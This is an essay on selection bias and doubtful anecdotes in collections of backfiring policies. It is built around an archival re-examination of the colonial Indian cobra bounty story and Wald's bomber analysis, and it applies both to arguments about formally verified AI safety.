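# Selection Bias and Doubtful Stories in Catalogues of Unintended Consequences

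## What these catalogues are and what people conclude from them

Economics teachers often tell a story in which the British authorities in Delhi offered a bounty for every dead cobra to reduce the number in the city. People began to breed cobras for the money, and when officials noticed, they stopped paying. The breeders then released their snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before.

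The story that people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty is doubtful. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a report from an Indian snake-rescue organisation, found no contemporary record of anyone doing so. The story circulates anyway. Consequences' *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras*, an issue of an email newsletter, presents it as fact and blames a reward that depended only on killing snakes and did not limit how many people could produce first.

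Books, articles and websites collect stories like this one, and some writers use the collections to argue that an AI system with a mathematical proof of its safety could go wrong in the same way. A catalogue here is a collection of cases that somebody chose because something went wrong, such as a chapter on failed policies, a web list of bounties that backfired or a database of AI incidents. Most of the entries concern an optimized intervention, meaning a policy, programme or machine that pursues an explicit, measured target, such as the number of dead cobras handed in. The damage in these stories usually comes from an omitted variable, something that matters and that the intervention affects, but that is missing from both the target and the planners' model of the world.

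Two quite different things can then go wrong. A side effect is harm to an omitted variable while the intervention meets its target. Suppose a city pays its bus company for punctuality, and the drivers, to keep to the timetable, pull away before slower passengers have reached the door. The buses do run on time, and some people can no longer catch one. A perverse result is worse, because the intervention aggravates the very thing it was meant to improve. The US Army got one at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2007–2008, when it paid hunters $40 for each feral pig's tail and the local pig population grew. (Cheating seems to have played little part. The bait fed the pigs well, and the hunters preferred big trophy males, whose deaths hardly slow a herd's breeding.)

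Catalogues tend to mix side effects with perverse results, but the two call for different responses because only side effects come with a real gain to weigh against the harm. A sensible person might decide to keep the punctual buses, for example, and fix the boarding.

### Merton, Hirschman and the uses of backfire

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton began the systematic study of such outcomes with his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Scholars almost unanimously credit it with launching the debate, according to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Merton wanted to know why people fail to foresee the results of their actions, and Mica lists the causes he gave: ignorance and complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy" of interests, basic values, and public predictions. The immediacy of interests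 comes closest to the omitted variable, since it describes a person who wants the immediate result so much that he does not consider the others. Public predictions differ from the other causes because a forecast can change how people behave, and so prevent the thing it forecast.

Nothing on Merton's list is peculiar to disasters. A pleasant surprise can have the same causes as a nasty one.

The economist Albert O. Hirschman asked who talks about unintended consequences, and why. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988) was the first version of the argument in his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He kept finding the same three objections in two centuries of polemic against reform. He named them futility (the reform will do nothing), jeopardy (it will endanger some earlier achievement) and perversity (it will backfire). The book, as quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*,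 defines the perversity thesis as the claim that any purposive action to improve things "only serves to exacerbate the condition one wishes to remedy".

Hirschman's examples are deliberately repetitive. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy, and Hirschman grants that his foresight was uncanny. Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that democracy would turn into the rule of bureaucrats. In 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote that the English Poor Laws, "formed to relieve the distressed, have been the arch-creator of distress". In 1984 Charles Murray wrote of American welfare programmes that "we tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead". The computer modeller Jay Forrester made the same claim in 1971 in terms of feedback loops.

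Hirschman offered reasons why people find it appealing to argue that a measure will backfire. Opponents of a popular goal do not like to attack it openly, so they endorse it, sincerely or not, and then argue that the measure will bring about its opposite. The argument is simple and, if true, devastating. It also flatters whoever makes it, because it implies that everyone else doesn't understand the effects of what they are doing.

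None of that shows that the argument is false. He gave equal weight to a separate claim, that perverse results do occur but far less often than people allege. He thought people neglected three kinds of case. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and people pay them little attention because they pose no urgent problem. Some policies have hardly any unintended consequences. And when a side effect does reduce the intended benefit, some of the benefit usually survives. Seatbelts may make a few drivers careless, for example, but he thought it quite unlikely that compulsory belts would raise the total number of fatal accidents. He also thought that governments that make the same kind of decision repeatedly have a good chance of noticing a backfire and correcting it.

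Hirschman had come across one such story himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, that was supposed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants, so the law created landless labourers. Hirschman grew suspicious of how automatically people repeated this, went through the historical record, and concluded that the law had accomplished several useful things.

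The same worry applies to harms that people only imagine. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman described a memorandum that circulated during an American debate on deducting child support from absent fathers' wages. It was intended to list every conceivable repercussion, such as fathers pressing for abortions, taking off-the-books jobs, or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman pointed out that being able to imagine such reactions is little evidence of how often they will happen.

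Critics found Hirschman's exercise unfair. A reviewer in the free-market Mises Review objected that anyone who accepts a proposal's aims has virtually no way to oppose it except to argue that it will fail to achieve them. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since an argument is not wrong just because it is common. Hirschman had also said that he was not trying to dispute the substance of the case against welfare. He noted that whoever is out of power tends to use such arguments, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux (2022)*, a later look at the three theses, finds them on both left and right. Even so, people have standing reasons to want to argue that a policy will backfire. A catalogue of backfires can therefore serve a cause, so it is worth asking how the cases got into it.

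### Selection, survival and base rates

Suppose someone tries to find out how dangerous ladders are by interviewing people in a fracture ward who were hurt using one. Everyone in this sample fell, because the ward admits people only after they are injured. Each patient may be telling the truth, but the sample still can't be used to estimate the danger. This is selection bias, error that arises because the way the cases were found is related to their outcome.

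Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which people see only the cases that passed some filter. Visitors to an old town may admire how solidly people used to build because they don't see the shoddy houses that fell down. A case enters a catalogue of unintended consequences only if somebody noticed the harm, wrote it down and thought it worth retelling. The chance of this happening for a given kind of case is its recording probability, which is probably low for a policy that did its job and hurt nobody. Hirschman remarked that such situations "tend to be entirely neglected", which applies to his own subject as much as to anyone's list.

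A fracture ward treats people who fell off ladders but not those who climbed safely, so you can't use its cases to work out what share of climbs end in a serious fall. A catalogue of unintended consequences has the same limitation. Calculating the base rate, the share of all interventions of a kind that caused serious harm, requires the total number of those interventions, including the harmless ones.

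A collection of failures does not show how common failure is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites other authors' figures that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. An album of collapsed bridges from either period could be equally thick and alarming, so somebody who had only the album could not tell whether one bridge in four falls down or fewer than one in 250.

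Even with a good count, one has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases used to predict a new one. A new motorway bridge could be compared with other bridges, other motorway works, or everything its contractor has built, and these groups may have very different base rates.

(An album of collapses is still a fine thing for a bridge engineer to own. It is a good source on how bridges fall and a poor one on how often.)

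### Verified AI

Dalrymple and colleagues bring up the bridges because they want AI to have something like what theory gave civil engineering. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers can miss failures. They call their family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Verified AI, the part most relevant here, is an AI system, or its outputs, together with a proof that a stated safety specification holds within a stated world model. The wider family also includes weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The scheme has three parts.

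The world model is the mathematical description of the world within which the proof holds. It is used to predict what will happen if the system takes a given action. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. People are hard to model because nobody can write a description of them that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every one.

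A safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. Engineers routinely write them for automatic controllers, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region. Nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice, because harm depends on countless facts about the listener and has no sharp boundary. A designer can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is also the worry behind most of the bounty stories.

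The verifier checks the proof that the specification holds in the world model. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is comparatively easy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so people would have to understand only the checker, not the AI system itself.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about lawful driving and avoiding collisions. The world model would cover other road users, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If an assumption failed, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules would take over.

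A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest discounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most one in a thousand at each step, a proof that covers a hundred steps justifies about 90% confidence in the real world. They also require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. But if the specification for a dam's controller covers flooding and nothing that bears on fish, the model can leave out the fish and still comply. A specification as broad as "no human comes to harm" would require modelling far more of the world and would be far harder to write.

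Verified AI in open-ended settings is still largely a plan. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described strong guarantees as very burdensome to obtain even for relatively simple properties of software. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably (2026)* presents world models that an agent can both learn and formally analyse as a vision for the next generation of agents, with early results that suggest it is feasible.

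### The inference

Put a catalogue beside this plan and an argument suggests itself. The planners in the stories also had a target and some picture of the world, and the harm came through something that was in neither. A proof that they would hit the target would have made them more confident and no safer. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The cases happened as told.
2. Optimizing a target with omitted variables caused the harm.
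3. The cases are typical of optimized interventions.
4. Verified AI resembles those interventions in the relevant way.

People conclude from these catalogues that a verified AI system is likely to seriously harm something its specification and world model leave out, even though the proof is correct.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Checking whether the cases happened as told takes archival research, and a story told as fact without adequate evidence that it happened that way is apocryphal. The premise about causes can fail even when every date and figure in a story is right. Friends of Snakes Society mentions colonial officials who falsified records or paid inflated claims in earlier wildlife bounty schemes, and a scheme that loses money because clerks steal from it is poor evidence about targets. The premise that the cases are typical is a claim about a base rate, so it needs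 a denominator. The premise that verified AI resembles a case such as a pig bounty "in the relevant way" is a claim about reference classes, and no one can test it until that phrase is defined.

People sometimes draw a weaker conclusion from the same stories, that a verified system *could* do harm of this sort. This conclusion does not need the premise about typicality, since one genuine case of the right kind would be enough.

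## The arithmetic of inferring from a list of failures

Suppose that governments have carried out N interventions of some kind, and that a share p of them (the base rate) caused serious harm. A harmful intervention gets into the catalogue with probability a, and a harmless one with probability b. (Harmless cases do get in now and then, for instance because a compiler wants a contrast.) The catalogue will then hold about Npa harmful cases and N(1 − p)b harmless ones. Divide the harmful cases by the total and N cancels, which leaves the harmful share of the catalogue:

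pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Anyone can count this share by going through the entries. But the formula has three unknowns in it, and quite different values of the three give the same share. Here are two imaginary histories with 10,000 interventions each:

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 1% | 50% |
| Harmful interventions | 100 | 5,000 |
| Their recording probability, a | 50% | 1% |
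| Harmful entries | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless interventions | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Their recording probability, b | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Harmless entries | about 5 | 5 |

Both histories produce a catalogue of about 55 entries, 91% of them harmful. A reader who has only the catalogue can't tell whether one intervention in a hundred goes wrong or one in two.

The odds of harm among the entries are the odds of harm among all interventions, multiplied by a/b. In the first history a harmful case was 1,000 times as likely as a harmless one to get in, and in the second it was 10 times as likely. A catalogue with ten harmful entries for every harmless one fits a base rate of 91% if a/b is 1, 50% if it is 10, 9% if it is 100 and 1% if it is 1,000. The entries contain no information about a/b, so the base rate can't be inferred from them alone.

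Many catalogues include no harmless cases, so b is zero and the harmful share is 100% for any base rate above zero.

Gathering more entries in the same way doesn't help distinguish the two histories. If the compilers cover ten times as many interventions, both histories yield about 500 harmful entries and 50 harmless ones. If they search twice as hard and so double both a and b, both yield 100 and 10. A bigger catalogue gives a more precise estimate of the share of entries that are harmful, but that share is 91% in both histories.

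### Wald's bombers

Statisticians like to illustrate missing cases with a story about bombers. In the usual telling, American planes in 1943 came home with many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and the military planned to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come home.

Wald did write about this problem, in memoranda for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) gives an example in which 400 planes set out. Of these, 320 return untouched, 32 return with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 planes don't return, and nobody knows how many hits they took.

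Wald first supposed that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, q. Then he imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, which can't bring anything down. A plane survives two real hits with probability q², so if 20 planes came back with two hits, about 20/q² planes would have taken two dummy ones. Adding up the planes in this way for every number of hits has to give 80, the number that did not come back untouched:

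32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit brings down about 15% of the planes that take it. By this estimate, about 12 of the 20 lost planes fell to their first hit and 5 to their second.

The method divides each count of visible cases by the chance that such a case stays visible. It would work on a catalogue too, if anyone knew how likely each kind of case was to be recorded. Wald could calculate q only because he knew that 400 planes had set out. If he had known only about the 380 that returned, any value of q would have fitted, including 1, which would mean that hits never bring a plane down.

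He also had to assume that enemy fire caused every loss, and that a damaged plane was no easier to bring down than an intact one. The last assumption is doubtful, so in his second memorandum he assumed only that each further hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. This gives limits instead of a single value. In the example, the first hit brings down at most 15% of the planes that take it.

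*Gone with the Planes* (Fe, 2022) treats this as a forerunner of what the economist Charles Manski calls partial identification, in which the analyst reports the whole range that the data and the assumptions allow. To apply this to a catalogue, suppose there were 10,000 interventions, and the catalogue holds 50 harmful and 5 harmless ones. Without any assumption about the other 9,945, the base rate of harm could be anything from 0.5% to 99.95%. If harmful cases are at least as likely to be recorded as harmless ones, the upper limit falls to 91%. If you can show that at least one harmful case in ten is recorded, it falls to 5%. For harms that hardly anyone could miss, such as a collapsed bridge, almost all cases are recorded, so dividing the catalogue's count of harmful cases by the total number of interventions gives a decent estimate.

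The story about the armour has much weaker support than the mathematics. The mathematician Casselman reviewed the sources for *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found very few. Of the eight memoranda, five estimate the chance of surviving a given number of hits, and just one deals with different parts of the plane. Wald doesn't say in them what the military should do. As Casselman understands it, the group's policy was to answer the questions it got and leave the decisions to the military. Casselman charitably calls the scene in which Wald corrects the officers and they take his advice "plausible reconstruction".

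Casselman later decided that his indignation had been overblown, after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a 1980 note by W. Allen Wallis, who had worked in the group. Wallis recalled that the military did tend to favour protecting the parts with the most holes, and that Wald, assuming that hits fell evenly over the planes, worked out methods for estimating each part's vulnerability. This first-hand account supports the central idea, although Wallis wrote it nearly forty years afterwards. Whether anyone moved any armour as a result is still unknown.

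Others have added to the tale. In Outlook India's version, the RAF armoured its planes on Wald's advice and its losses fell, though Wald worked for an American group. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the well-known picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, rather than to Wald. In about 2005, Moll "hastily plotted fictitious red dots" on the outline of a plane he had picked at random. Liu points out that some of the dots, in Moll's picture and in later ones, are around the fuel tanks, which the Luftwaffe regarded as the weak spot, so returning planes ought not to have had holes there.

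Even the memoranda survived partly by luck. Wallis found a box of the group's old papers when he moved house around 1980. Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses read all of them and kept only Wald's work. According to the centre's page on Wald (1980), analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

The reasoning about missing planes is arithmetic, so it would hold even if the armour story were false. A story about a bounty, however, is evidence of what bounties do only if it happened.

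### Clean records

People also infer that harm is rare from a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. Such a run gives a usable upper bound on the rate of harm, provided that nobody picked the cases for having gone well. If harm occurs independently in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean cases the bound is about 1%, so if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.

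This assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. If a harmful case comes to light only with probability d, each case shows visible harm with probability pd, so 3/n is a bound on pd, and the bound on p is 3/(nd). If d is 0.25, the 300 clean cases rule out only rates above 4%. If d is 0.01, they rule out practically nothing.

For side effects, d may well be small, because often nobody measures the omitted variable. The city that pays for punctual buses times them at every stop but may keep no record of the passengers they leave behind, so it could run 300 routes for years without a recorded failure.

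The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred routes run by one company under one contract are closer to a single case, since a flaw in the contract would affect all of them. The upper bound on the rate of harm also falls slowly as cases are added. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 3,000 cases with no known harm if every harm is discovered, and 12,000 if only a quarter are.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

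Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to explain revolutions, wars and economic miracles by studying examples of them. Methodologists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or picking cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Compilers of catalogues of unintended consequences do the same.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) argues that when fast-growing countries share a trait, we can't call the trait a cause without checking whether slow-growing countries lack it. Geddes's first example was the belief that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments controlled organised labour. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared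 the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. She did not claim to have refuted the idea, since other factors could be hiding a real effect.

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba were blunter in their 1994 textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*. They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" from studies in which every case has the same outcome (quoted in Collier and Mahoney's 1996 *Insights and Pitfalls*), and they advised researchers to "avoid them!" A few pages later they allow that such a study may be a useful first step and can suggest hypotheses.

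Collier and Mahoney accept a good deal of the warning. In their illustration, the line relating a cause to its effect has a slope of 0.77, which drops to 0.18 when they keep only the cases with high outcomes. The slope drops because a case with a weak cause enters the selected group only if something else raised its outcome, so these other factors are unusually strong in the group. Studying the selected cases closely doesn't remove the bias, because a researcher who does so is likely to discover the other factors and may then wrongly suppose that they matter just as much everywhere.

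Policies that ended in famous disasters probably had several things wrong with them at once, so someone who reads a catalogue of them may come to think that a badly chosen target does more damage by itself than it usually does.

But Collier and Mahoney think a blanket ban goes too far. When people know little about an outcome, a close study of one or two cases can teach more than a shallow comparison of many, because the researcher learns what is worth measuring. A researcher can also ask what would have happened in the same case without the supposed cause. And cases with the same outcome can rule out explanations by what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, since a factor missing from even one of them isn't necessary for the outcome.

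A single bounty that backfired without cheating would refute the claim that bounties backfire only when people cheat, so testing the claim doesn't require a list of successful bounties. The Fort Benning pig bounty comes close to such a case, because cheating seems to have played little part in it.

Geddes concedes much of this. She calls such studies "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about" and says that they identify plausible causes, but denies that they can test the theories they suggest. She is right about theories that a cause tends to produce an outcome. However, such studies can test a claim that a cause is necessary, since one case of the outcome without the cause would refute it.

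Geddes disagrees more sharply with Collier and Mahoney about which cases belong in the comparison. Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure helps to set off social revolutions. Geddes tested this claim on Latin America. She found seven serious military defeats that were not followed by a revolution within 20 years, two revolutions that were not preceded by such a defeat, and one revolution that did follow a defeat, in Bolivia in 1952. Collier and Mahoney replied that Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba.

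They also noticed that the correlation Geddes found between labour repression and growth was stronger among the fast growers, although picking countries with high growth ought to weaken a correlation. They suspected that the choice and scoring of countries explained part of the difference. Her check on the more advanced developing countries, for example, seems to leave out three of the seven East Asian ones. Even with a denominator, somebody has to decide which cases to include, which is the reference class problem again, and no formula solves it.

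### One case, several cases or a count

How much a catalogue can support depends on the claim. One sound case is enough to show that a side effect or a perverse result can happen.

To show that unintended consequences arise through a particular mechanism, such as people producing more of whatever earns the reward, you usually need several cases. Any one case may have another explanation, such as a wet year that was good for snakes or a dishonest clerk. Those other explanations will differ among cases from different places and periods that share the same mechanism.

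A claim about how often harm happens needs both a denominator and some idea of how many harmful cases nobody recorded. "Most backfires happen this way" is also about frequency, although it sounds like a claim about a mechanism. Its denominator is all backfires, including unrecorded ones, and those with a neat mechanism may be far more likely to be recorded.

The claim that something can happen is fairly robust to false entries. Suppose a catalogue has five cases, each with an even chance of being true. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 31 in 32, or about 97%. But if all five retell one anecdote, the chance is only 50%.

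Claims about mechanisms are more vulnerable to false entries. People who invent or improve an anecdote tend to give it a clear cause and a fitting end, so the false entries may well be the ones that show the mechanism most clearly. Several of them can seem to confirm one another when they share only a moral that storytellers like. False entries can also seem to refute a true claim, since one invented counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the claim that something happens "only when people cheat".

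Claims about frequency are least reliable when the real harm is rare. Suppose that 10 interventions in 10,000 did serious harm and that half of those were catalogued, giving 5 true entries. Suppose also that for one harmless intervention in a thousand, somebody made up a disaster or blamed the intervention for one it didn't cause. That adds about 10 false entries, so two thirds of the catalogue is wrong even though false stories are uncommon. An analyst who knew the denominator, and knew that half of all harmful cases get recorded, but assumed every entry was true, would estimate a base rate of 0.3%, three times the true one.

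## The Delhi cobra bounty in the colonial records

The Delhi story contains six claims, and the evidence for them varies so much that it makes sense to grade each separately.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The British paid for dead cobras | Very strong, for several provinces |
| They did so in Delhi | Indirect: Delhi's province had a snake reward, but no known document shows anyone in the city claiming it |
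| People bred cobras for the money | Rumours for decades, but no known case; some people did hatch wild eggs |
| Officials found out and cancelled the reward | Officials cut one big scheme, probably over its cost; no sign that they had caught a breeder |
| The breeders released their snakes | None |
| Cobras became more numerous | None, since nobody counted them |

### Madras, Bangalore and Bengal

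Sir Joseph Fayrer, a doctor who headed the Medical Board of the India Office in London, estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India. Doctors had no treatment that worked, so governments paid for dead snakes. Friends of Snakes Society, which has assembled most of the documents about these schemes, found in Fayrer's paper that Bombay had already been offering rewards for more than fifteen years when Madras started in 1872.

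Madras offered two annas, or threepence, for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, about a third of the year's total of more than 1.25 million. The year's rewards cost the government £15,728. In May 1873 the government restricted the reward to cobras and halved it to one anna.

In September 1873 a London newspaper, the Morning Advertiser, reported this cut, citing a medical weekly. It said the Madras government seemed to have decided that killing snakes could cost too much. "It was alleged", the writer added, that some people bred cobras to get the reward. He gave this little weight, because Madras had so much scrubland that there seemed to be no limit to the snakes people could catch.

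The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government's concern was clearly financial. That is probably right, although the society relies on a journalist's guess and not on the government's own account of its reasons. The terms of the order also suggest a financial motive, because it dropped the reward for every snake except the cobra, which officials would hardly have done if they thought people were breeding cobras. They did not cancel the cobra reward either, since Fayrer's 1878 list of rewards still has Madras paying one anna.

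Breeders can't have supplied many of these snakes. Fayrer (1892) wrote in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* that a cobra lays 20 to 30 eggs. Breeding the snakes handed in during March 1873 would therefore have taken at least 14,000 captive clutches, only a year after the scheme had begun with 74 snakes. A few people could still have been breeding snakes while many others caught wild ones.

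Dr Edward Nicholson, whose manual for students, *Indian snakes*, came out the next year, ran a bounty trial in Bangalore, in the state of Mysore, in 1873. *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), a British Library blog post by John O'Brien, who works on the India Office's records, describes the trial from the official file. Nicholson offered eight annas a cobra, and people from one group of villages sent him bags of as many as 20 at a time. Many preferred to bring their snakes alive and leave the killing to him. When he cut the reward to three annas, he received far fewer cobras.

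Nicholson concluded that no bounty rate would work. A low rate would bring in too few cobras to make a difference. A high rate would lead people to look for cobras in distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market". The government would keep paying without limit, while Bangalore had nearly as many cobras as ever. He advised leaving people to kill cobras or not as they pleased, and the chief commissioner of Mysore agreed.

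Nicholson's prediction is the closest anyone in these records comes to the modern moral, and he had handed out the reward money himself. He expected a high reward to lead people to import and store cobras, but he did not mention breeding or report catching anyone collecting rewards this way. In Hirschman's terms, he was predicting futility at great expense. The result would not have been perverse, because he expected about the same number of cobras as before.

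Bengal had the opposite problem, with most divisions reporting no cobras at all. Its trial ran for six months from November, outside the snake season, and paid two annas, about a day's ordinary wage, for dangerous and uncertain work. In Howrah, people had to bring each cobra in alive, which could mean a journey of several hours. In December 1874 the Friend of India and Statesman called the experiment an "almost complete failure".

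Two years later the Driffield Times, a Yorkshire paper, reported that people had killed 82,391 cobras in Bengal in 1875. It repeated an insinuation that Hindus had reared nine-tenths of them in their back yards. As Friends of Snakes Society points out, that would be over 74,000 home-bred cobras. The society asks how breeding could take a scheme from dozens of snakes in one year to 82,000 in the next. The likely answer, from the society's own documents, is that a scheme that runs through the rains, when snakes are about, collects vastly more than one that runs in winter. The bounty rate may also have raised the count, since Bengal was paying four annas by 1878.

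### The government of Bombay asks the naturalists

Meanwhile, officials had begun to use the idea in their arguments. On 23 April 1877 the government of Bombay reviewed its figures for 1876, when people had destroyed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 in Satara. Snakes still killed far more people than other animals did, so the government considered raising the reward, but decided against it because there could be "little doubt" that paying more would "put a premium on breeding them".

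The resolution, as Friends of Snakes Society describes it, gives no example of a breeder. It does show that the idea of breeding was more than newspaper gossip, because senior officials thought it obvious that people would breed snakes if the bounty were high enough. But this was a prediction, and the officials had a decision to justify. An actual case would have been the best support for their argument, so they probably didn't know of one.

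Ten years later the government of Bombay asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether there was likely to be any truth in rumours that people in Satara and Ratnagiri frequently bred snakes for the reward. The society's honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied on 8 June 1887 that he had "no hesitation" in calling this "highly improbable", and that a Mr Vidal thoroughly agreed. The society's journal printed part of Phipson's letter as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887).

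Phipson considered the four venomous snakes that mattered in the two districts. To his knowledge, the cobra had never bred in captivity. Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed them without a very carefully built snake house. The krait was not common there.

He also thought he knew where the rumours came from. The "junglemen" often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young turned out to be venomous. Some people might also have caught pregnant saw-scaled vipers, which were very common in Ratnagiri, and kept them for a short time to claim for the young as well. Phipson thought that keeping the vipers did little or no harm, and that the government should encourage people to keep the eggs.

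Friends of Snakes Society calls this an expert investigation, but Phipson's letter reads like an informed opinion. Nothing in the printed extract suggests that he or Vidal went to the villages or questioned anyone there. His remark about cobras reflects what naturalists had seen, and villagers may have managed things that naturalists had not seen. Zoos and snake farms have since bred cobras, so it is biologically possible. His answer also covers only two districts, both very far from Delhi.

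According to the letter, part of the rumour was true, because people were raising young snakes to sell to the government. Taking home a nest of eggs could have paid well. Fayrer's list for 1878 gives Bombay's reward as half an anna to four annas. A clutch of 20 to 30 eggs would then have been worth between 10 and 120 annas if every egg hatched, or five to sixty days' wages at the Bengal rate of two annas a day.

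Even so, hatching wild eggs would not have left Delhi with more cobras than before, which is how the story ends. The eggs were already there, and each hatchling killed for the reward meant one fewer wild cobra. The government may have got poor value, since most of the hatchlings would probably have died young anyway. To increase the number of cobras, people would have had to keep adult snakes, breed them, and raise their young, when they could have killed and sold the adults instead.

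After Phipson's letter, the journal added a closing sentence saying that district officers frequently referred to rumours of "such practices" and that, as the subject interested both the naturalist and the economist, "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better". "Such practices" could mean breeding, or only the keeping of eggs and pregnant vipers that Phipson had just described. On either reading, the people who published his opinion did not think it had settled the matter.

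The Friends of Snakes Society report quotes the letter accurately but leaves out this sentence, and it describes the reply as "unequivocal". Phipson was unequivocal about what he believed, but without the sentence a reader would think the naturalists had settled the question, when they had asked for someone to look into it.

### A doctor and a member of parliament

Fayrer returned to the breeding objection on 24 November 1891, in a note on the government's report about deaths from animals in 1890. He called the objection "obviously a futile one", because venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding them ever to pay. The Home Department in Calcutta circulated his note to the provincial governments in January 1892, so the objection was evidently still current among them.

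Fayrer's view that breeding was implausible seems less useful as evidence because he was pressing for an organised system of rewards throughout India. The fear of breeding was an objection to that policy, so he had every reason to play it down, and his opinion would carry more weight if he had opposed rewards. Friends of Snakes Society argues instead that his testimony is especially useful because he was an advocate of killing snakes.

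His argument about how long a snake takes to reach full size also holds only if the government refused to pay for small ones, but Phipson's junglemen expected to be paid for hatchlings.

By 1907 the rumour had reached the House of Commons. Hansard (1907), the official record of debates, records that a member named Rees asked John Morley, the Secretary of State for India, whether the government still offered rewards for snakes. Rees assumed that the rewards encouraged "professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes", and suggested saving the money. Morley neither accepted nor denied the claim about breeding. He answered that local governments could offer rewards if they saw fit, and that he saw no need to interfere because the total did not usually exceed £200 a year.

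Rees gave no example, so his question shows only that a member of parliament could by then state the rumour as a fact. Morley's answer is more informative because it includes a sum. Madras alone had spent £15,728 in its first year. In 1880 people killed 212,776 snakes across India for 11,663 rupees, according to *Snakes and Wild Beasts in India*, a newspaper article of 1883. That is less than one anna a snake, and roughly £1,200 in total at the exchange rate implied by the Madras figures. The governments of India thus let the snake rewards dwindle over several decades, whereas in the story they end them abruptly when they discover a fraud. A single district may still have stopped paying suddenly.

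### Whether snakes became more common

Nobody counted the cobras in British India before or after a bounty. The closest thing to a count is Nicholson's estimate of about 1,000 cobras per square mile around Bangalore, which can't have been much more than a guess.

Better recording is a more likely explanation than a bounty that backfired for the rise in snakebite deaths in Madras, which the British Library's post puts at 1,033 in 1871–72 and 2,094 in 1872–73, the year of the great bounty. Recorded deaths from wild animals rose even faster over the same two years, from 227 to 519, and snake breeding would not explain that. *Killed By Poisonous Snakes*, a newspaper summary of the Indian government's returns for 1876, similarly suggests that an unfavourable set of figures might reflect better reporting and not greater mortality.

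A writer in The Spectator in August 1889 found that the average number of deaths in the government's tables, which cover wild animals as well as snakes, stayed "pretty constant". He concluded that the rewards did nothing to reduce it. This would fit Nicholson's prediction of futility, but it is weak evidence even for that, because if officials were recording a growing share of the deaths, a constant total would hide a real decline.

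The Field did report one unplanned change. In October 1875 it said there had been "a great increase of birds" at the Sydapet farm in Madras, which had paid for dead snakes, squirrels and rats. The superintendent thought this an advantage. Friends of Snakes Society suspects the farm had damaged the food chain, but cites no evidence of this. Hardly anyone retells the story, as Hirschman might have predicted.

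### How the story got to Delhi

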